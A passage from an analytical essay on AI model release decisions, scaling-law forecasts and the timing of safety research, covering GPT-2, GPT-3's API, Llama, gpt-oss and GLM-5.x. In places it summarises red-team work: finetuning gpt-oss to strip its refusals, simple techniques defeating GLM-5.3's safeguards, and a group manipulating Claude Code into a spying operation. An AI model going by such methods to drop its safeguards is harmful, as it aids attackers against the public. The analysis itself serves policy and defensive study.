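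It is also unclear whether any result would have changed OpenAI's plans. By November it knew that readers believed the text, that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors weren't accurate enough, but it still published the model. It had left the decision open in August, when it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan, but it never specified what finding would stop the release.

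Waiting had limited value from the start because other groups could reproduce GPT-2, and OpenAI didn't know how quickly they would do so or whether they would publish. Some followed OpenAI's example and held back, but OpenAI could not have counted on that. A short delay was still reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February, because it had little downside, OpenAI could end it at any time, and OpenAI might learn something by waiting. The case for delay was weaker by August, when more than five groups had replicated the model. Once the Brown students published theirs, further delay could protect hardly anyone.

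## Releasing models after the scaling laws, 2020 to 2025

OpenAI faced a harder version of the GPT-2 decision with GPT-3, because the model was far more capable and the scaling laws gave good reason to expect better ones soon. It chose a middle course, selling access to the model while keeping the weights private.

### A service that OpenAI could switch off

In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced an API, an interface that let other people's programs send text to GPT-3 and receive its continuation. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the model: selling access would help pay for research, few organisations other than large companies could afford to run the model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

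OpenAI began with a private trial for selected companies and researchers. Customers who wanted to offer an application to the public first had to pass a review of who would use it, how they might abuse it, and how freely they could generate text. OpenAI worried most about applications that let people produce large amounts of text on any subject. It said it would cut off anyone who used the service for harassment, spam, radicalisation or faked grassroots campaigns. Within months, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access and had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

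In the earlier release example, controlled access was worth 18, more than either waiting or publishing the weights, if the developer could withdraw a harmful model before it did any damage. The GPT-3 service was therefore close to the best choice under the option-value argument. That doesn't prove that OpenAI chose it out of caution, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to choose it.

Keeping models closed limited outside research. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers need the weights for several kinds of safety and interpretability work. Companies also regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

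### What OpenAI learned from use

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that in nearly two years of running the service it had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but many of them wanted to use the model for other purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies.

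OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer text, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. The mistake was easy to correct because OpenAI could change the limits at any time.

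The GPT-2 studies of 2019 could not have supplied this evidence. Someone might have anticipated medical spam, but could not have known how common it would be without observing real users. Delay is therefore less valuable than it looks if the developer uses it only for private tests, and a small, monitored release can provide better evidence than a longer wait.

Evidence from use also has gaps. OpenAI did not publish a count for each kind of misuse or estimate how many misusers it had missed. It admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy, and that standard tests for harmful text often didn't reflect the misuse it saw. Its internal attempts to measure the effects on society had "often raised more questions than answers".

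OpenAI also reported that its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions, grew out of its work on long-term alignment, and that customers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. Some of the spending on alignment was therefore worthwhile whether or not the feared dangers arrived, which strengthens the case for starting safety research early.

In September 2025 Anthropic's monitoring led it to much more serious misuse than spam, a spying operation against about 30 organisations. According to the think tank BISI, a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, into carrying out most of the work. Anthropic's control over access did not prevent the attack, but it gave the company a chance to notice and intervene. A developer cannot monitor how people use a model in this way once they have downloaded its weights.

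### Iterative deployment and its critics

OpenAI made learning from each release a general principle in its 2025 statement on iterative deployment. It argued that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. But if a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI said it might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

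The principle depends on each system resembling the next, an assumption Robert Trager had questioned. OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. For example, its lessons from spammers' use of GPT-3 have limited bearing on a model that can break into a computer network by itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, published a more fundamental objection in a series that presents its authors' individual views. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that OpenAI hopes to build an AI capable enough to help solve the alignment problem. It argues that nobody knows whether a model will reach that level before it can cause a global catastrophe, and that if OpenAI is wrong about the order, nobody will be left to learn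 from the mistake.

The reply also questions what OpenAI means by gradual progress. Progress can follow a predictable trend and still be extremely fast, and OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years. The reply treats a decent chance of extinction as a reason to wait, and puts the burden of proof on the company. It compares OpenAI's stance on uncertainty with tobacco and oil company advertisements that cited scientific doubt about their products' harm.

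The release example, in which the service was worth 18 because the developer withdrew a harmful model in time, can illustrate where the two sides disagree. If a harmful model instead does harm H before the developer discovers the problem, and the chance that the model is harmful is 0.2, the service is worth 18 − 0.2H. If private tests would reveal the same problem, waiting is worth 8 and is better when H exceeds 50. If only use can reveal it, the alternative is to keep the model private, which is worth 0, so the service is better until H reaches 90. The harm from medical spam is far below both thresholds, while the harm from extinction is so far above them that it would rule out release even if its probability were much lower than 20%.

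The main disagreement is over whether a disastrous failure would be preceded by smaller ones that people could survive and learn from. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 can't settle this, because GPT-3 was too weak to cause a disaster. MIRI's argument shows that a good record with weak models is poor grounds for releasing a much stronger one, even through a service, but it doesn't show that the smaller failures won't come first.

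### LLaMA and Llama 2

A developer cannot release a model's weights openly as a trial and then withdraw them if problems appear. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins a timeline of important open-weight models with LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

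Meta's plan resembled OpenAI's 2019 partnerships but had many more recipients, and one careless or disobedient recipient was enough to defeat it. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA as proof that restrictions on who may use published weights are hard to enforce. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but people could keep sharing them directly.

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 prices, more than a hundred times the cost of the Brown students' copy of GPT-2. Far fewer groups could have afforded to reproduce Llama 2, so withholding it would have protected the public for longer than withholding GPT-2 did.

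There were still good reasons to publish Llama 2. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Programmers can adapt it to languages that the developer neglected, and scientists can examine how it works. Meta also had evidence that OpenAI had lacked in 2019, because OpenAI had since reported on nearly two years of misuse of GPT-3, much of it petty. But OpenAI had monitored GPT-3's users and cut off those it caught misusing the model, so its experience was a weaker guide to what people would do with a model whose use nobody monitored. Publishing Llama 2 was a defensible risk given its modest abilities, but the same evidence wouldn't have justified publishing every later model.

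### The marginal-risk test

By 2024 the argument over open weights was hard to follow because people compared open models with different things. Some pointed out that a model could provide dangerous information, and others replied that a web search could too. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology.

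The test used by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study may still be right.

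They also worked through two cases, with opposite results.

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Before open models | Attackers and defenders already had automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| What open models had added by February 2024 | No known case of successful malicious use | Easy images of specific people, with several documented incidents |
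| Prospects for defence | Defenders can search for flaws first and fix them | The models run on a phone, so only the sharing of images and specialised models can be limited |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

By early 2024, the images described in the right-hand column had already harmed people, and no developer could withdraw the models used to make them. Yet people sometimes speak as if the harms of open weights were all hypothetical.

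The low rating for software flaws rested on the explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would stay roughly the same as models improved. An assessment like this can go out of date within a year or two, so it can support publishing a particular model but not a permanent policy of publishing.

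Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. Developers have used the idea of marginal risk without making many of the comparisons needed to show that the risk is low. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

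In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and prepare to act if the risks grew.

This was a policy of waiting and monitoring. It kept the government's options open on future models but did nothing about models developers published in the meantime. Such a policy works best if dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, because officials then have some notice before an open model catches up. It also requires the government to have some influence over whoever publishes that open model, and an American agency has little over a Chinese company.

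### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI returned to releasing open-weight models in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, although anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make them. They imagined an attacker who had expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

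They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with practice exercises. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also wanted to know whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

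OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either biology or hacking. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. On the remaining test, it was a point ahead. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the model might add a little to the biological risk.

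Training gpt-oss in hacking barely helped. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. These results were good evidence about gpt-oss but not about later open models, because developers were working hard to fix those weaknesses.

The procedure clearly improved on 2019, when OpenAI did not specify what finding would stop the release of GPT-2. But OpenAI judged the results itself and used fairly little training data, and a determined attacker might have used better tools. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

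They also warned about relying on marginal risk alone. If developers may publish any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best score by 50 points even though each passes the test. Developers therefore also need a limit that doesn't move when a competitor publishes a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes worst-case testing of this kind as necessary for open models but still uncommon a year after OpenAI's example.

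### After the weights were out

By February 2026, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, according to *Beyond the Binary*, which warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones in general ability. It also found that attackers could disable safeguards by retraining a model, and that nobody knew how well the newer protections worked in practice.

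The gap was smaller in hacking, and it was shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. AISI then tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier, and on long simulated attacks, it matched those released 7 months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

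AISI treats this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get an open equivalent. How much time they have depends partly on how well developers can prevent competitors from copying their closed models' capabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the output of two American models. Z.ai did not respond, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, controlled access is less reversible than it seems, because switching off a service doesn't remove what a competitor has already copied.

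Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, but the weights soon became public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help. Simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the team's simulated tests. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI found similar abilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry describe spending about $1,000 on computing to have GLM-5.3 work out flaws in the Firefox browser from published fixes and attack them before users had received the update.

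These experiments undermine the assumptions behind the low 2024 rating, but they measure ability rather than harm. Evidence of harm is harder to interpret. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Security researchers then disclosed a wave of critical flaws that people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

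A wave of disclosures can mean that defenders are doing their job, since they often publish flaws to get them fixed. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Nobody has published an estimate of whether open models have prevented more damage than they have caused.

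Misuse of open models will be difficult to measure. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had avoided the best closed models because the companies running them could see how they were used. With a capable open model, attackers can work unobserved. If so, publishing the weights increases misuse and removes the records that would reveal it. A year without reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a monitored service.

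Some people think this debate focuses on the wrong models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the most dangerous systems are the ones leading companies use internally to build their successors. The author works for a company that serves open models, but the argument is sound to the extent that rules about release can't address a danger that arises before release.

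They still matter for hacking, and Z.ai had better evidence in August 2026 than Meta had in 2023. In April, Anthropic had shown what a model of this kind could do, and had limited access to it so that defenders could start fixing flaws. Another few months would have let them fix more. Publishing GLM-5.3's weights was harder to justify at the time than publishing Llama 2's, whatever harm GLM-5.3 turns out to cause.

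## How well the known trend predicted what came next, 2020 to 2026

From January 2020, anyone deciding whether to release a model or pay for safety research could consult a published scaling law. Waiting for such evidence is useful only if it helps people predict more of what matters to their decision, and we can use six years of forecasts to check whether it did.

### An error in the advice

The law held up better than the advice Kaplan and colleagues drew from it. They recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind, for example, gave its Gopher model 280 billion parameters, over 100 billion more than GPT-3, but trained it on about the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens.

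Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

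Their formula has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had published in 2019:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

According to this formula, Gopher's limited size adds only 0.05 to its loss, while its limited text adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16. DeepMind had used compute on extra parameters for Gopher when training on more text would have reduced the loss far more.

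Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier mistake on training settings that made short runs look worse than necessary. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of it to Kaplan and colleagues using small models and not counting some of the parameters.

So for two years the best published evidence understated how capable a model developers could train with a given amount of compute. The difference in size also mattered for release, because a model a quarter of the size is much cheaper to run, and more people can use it once its weights are public. A regulator who looked only at parameter counts would have wrongly concluded that Chinchilla was less capable than earlier, larger models.

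### Smooth loss, uneven skills

Even a correct formula for the loss doesn't predict when models will gain particular skills. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) discussed the example of three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest got 80%, although the loss fell smoothly over the same range. Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was risky because predictable loss encourages developers to invest in larger models, while unpredictable skills make the consequences hard to anticipate.

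*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the apparent jumps in ability came mostly from how the tests were scored. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring rules, both of which can hide gradual improvement. With partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose steadily with model size.

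They were right about many of the graphs, but this is of limited help to forecasters. A program for breaking into a computer has to work as a whole, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to the public. Partial credit also helps only forecasters who have already thought of testing for the skill. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under the gentler scoring.

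Prediction improved where developers worked on it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes forecasting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict sudden jumps in capability. They finetuned small models on a single task, which made the jump appear at a smaller scale. In some cases they could then predict the jump for models with up to four times the compute. If developers quadruple their compute every year, this method gives up to a year's notice, and only for skills that somebody has chosen to test.

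### Scoring the forecasts

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered professional forecasters prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. These included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a later survey of 421 people. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own. FrontierMath, in the table, is a set of extremely hard math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

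| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters in 2021: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| The same forecasters: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| AI researchers in December 2024: when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Survey for 2025: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey for 2025: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
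| Todd in August 2025: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd in August 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The 2021 forecasters gave ranges as well as single figures, and both results fell in the far tails. They were a little unlucky with MATH, because the record score appeared on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

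The MMLU miss is connected to the scaling laws because Chinchilla set the record that beat the forecast. Forecasters who extrapolated from models built on the old scaling advice couldn't account for the gain from correcting it. Progress was slower than they expected on another of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers withstand pictures altered to fool them. Slower progress there alongside faster gains in ability was bad news for safety.

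The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, to make predictions and then try to change each other's minds. Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI forecasting two years in* that in the first round the superforecasters gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. A model reached 50% at about the time they answered. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

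Forecasters could do better with practice. In July 2022 Steinhardt listed the likely sources of improvement in AI performance, estimated how much each would add, and published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH and MMLU results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts, fairly close to the median.

Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often predicted a pace halfway between the old and the new. Second, Todd misjudged scores near the bottom of a scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will soon predict scores that are too low.

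The survey for 2025 is the best evidence that people could have got this right. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exact, and higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. Its forecast for a standard programming benchmark was too high, at 88% when the result was 80.9%. The respondents had no secret information, though they were hardly typical. Most came through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

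They were worse at predicting what the scores would lead to. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to High, which it did. A single event with a 30% chance proves little about their judgment, but Epoch AI found that many had doubted a model could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Developers have to answer that kind of question before releasing a model.

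Some forecasts were too cautious, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published it as a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised the figure to 75%.

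### The reported stall of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that scaling no longer brought worthwhile gains. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, is the stage that the scaling laws describe.

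Figures that OpenAI released two years later suggest these reports were largely right about pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had almost the same loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same figures as evidence that pretraining never stopped improving. The loss fell slightly, so the two sources disagree mainly about how slow improvement must be to count as a plateau.

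The reports of a stall were a poor guide to what models would be able to do, because developers had found another way to improve models. They had models write out their reasoning on problems with checkable answers and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. A few weeks after the reports, OpenAI announced o3, a model of this kind, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 had about the same pretraining loss as the earlier GPT-4o, but a capability score of 149 compared with GPT-4o's 127.

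Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around this time on several measures. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting the new training had not focused on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models.

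So someone who tracked only the loss would have concluded in late 2025 that little had changed since 2023. This would have been negative learning, much like that of the ozone researchers.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss does not reflect. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the loss does not reflect about half of all progress.

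### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to adopt the loss as a shared measure of progress, even if publishing it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. OpenAI had tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each into the typical probability that the model assigns to the right next token.

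| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In these terms, only seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that did original mathematics. Training methods also changed, so the difference in loss can't explain all of the improvement. But nobody in 2020, or even in 2023, could have known from a loss of 0.76 on this scale what the model would do. Pachocki's expectation about the next range is the same kind of guess, though better informed.

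The timing was also a surprise. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The scaling laws don't imply such a bend, because if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss under a power law falls by slightly less each year. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take roughly three to three and a half years at the old rate, but five or six months at the new one.

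The factor of seven could easily be wrong. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI conceded that its sample of code was small. Still, the later models' results in mathematics make it unlikely that the whole acceleration is an artefact.

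Twelve days before OpenAI's post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The project's main milestone is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

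Earlier revisions were smaller. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported almost no change and somewhat more confidence.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason for the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the extra speed due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% in their most aggressive model. They estimated that the speed-up from AI was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked much too fast in February.

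A lot depends on that one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would be multiplying the pace by only 1.24. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in their modelling. But their simpler extrapolations, some using other data, also put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A developer or government could reasonably doubt the exact date and still prepare for 2027.

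### How informative the evidence was, and how early it came

A developer deciding whether to release a model needed to know if it was harmful, and the scaling laws were almost useless for that. Waiting for a clearer trend before release therefore had little option value, but waiting for good tests could have a great deal.

A funder of safety research needed to know whether much more capable models were likely to arrive before the research was finished. The trend was informative on this question, despite the faulty advice and the missing skills, because most of the errors in the forecasts were underestimates of progress. A funder who trusted the published law in 2020 would have expected too little progress, but would still have known to start funding the research.

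How much protection a funder could still obtain depended on which signal it waited for. Suppose a programme takes five years and its protection builds up evenly over that time. Suppose also that the deadline is April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was good at finding security flaws.

| Signal to start | Notice before April 2026 | Share of the programme completed |
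|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws, January 2020 | 75 months | 100% |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 41 months | 68% |
| o3, December 2024 | 16 months | 27% |
| Faster fall in loss, February 2026 | 2 months | 3% |

In the earlier funding example, waiting was better than starting at once only if a late start kept at least 47% of the protection. By that standard, a funder could have waited for ChatGPT but not for o3. Real research progresses less evenly, and money can speed up some of it, so the exact shares mean little. But the early evidence was vague, and a funder who waited to learn which dangerous skill to expect would have had almost no time left.

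Forecasting errors further reduced the time people had to prepare. In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, which would have given planners more than four years. Scores reached 94% in thirteen months.

Secrecy caused part of the delay. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the company did not publish the record until November, so anyone outside OpenAI who was waiting for that signal got it nine months late. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in less than nine months.

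## Safety research begun early and safety research begun late, 2000 to 2026

A funder who starts before any warning sign appears has to pay people to study machines that nobody has built. Researchers were already arguing in 2014 about whether this was worthwhile, and much of the early work is now old enough to judge.

### When a year of work does most good

In 2014 Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out reasons to work on existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or its prospects) early and reasons to wait. The main reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. When dangers are decades away, people may work on the wrong one, or on the wrong part of the right one, or spend years on something later tools will make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same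 research done later.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. People who train early have longer to use their skills, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to go through stages in order, a property Ord called serial depth. He wasn't sure how much this mattered, since examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. In a then-recent survey, the median expert had given even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on building people and resources, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later.

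Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for more early research as a hedge. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have mattered more. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of each is proportional to

p × n / r,

where p is the probability that AI arrives in that period, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need the answer. The division by r comes from assuming that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, which is reasonable when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

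Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate the ratios.

| Work on early AI compared with work on later AI | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facing the problem | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Scarcity of other work | 10 | 1.4–30 |

Multiplying the medians makes work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later AI. But multiplying the lowest figures gives about an eighth, and multiplying the highest gives about 150, so the model alone is very weak evidence either way. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, where work attracts more work and the field keeps growing, work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. He concluded that the two were of similar value and that people might be neglecting the early case, partly because someone who spends twenty years on an unlikely danger will very probably look foolish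 afterwards.

The median odds imply an 18% chance that AI would arrive by 2035 rather than in the following fifty years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Ord's advice was reasonable given the survey, but the hedge now looks like the better choice. Ord had added a note to his essay accepting that Cotton-Barratt's effect could be large.

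### Mars and the missing fire alarm

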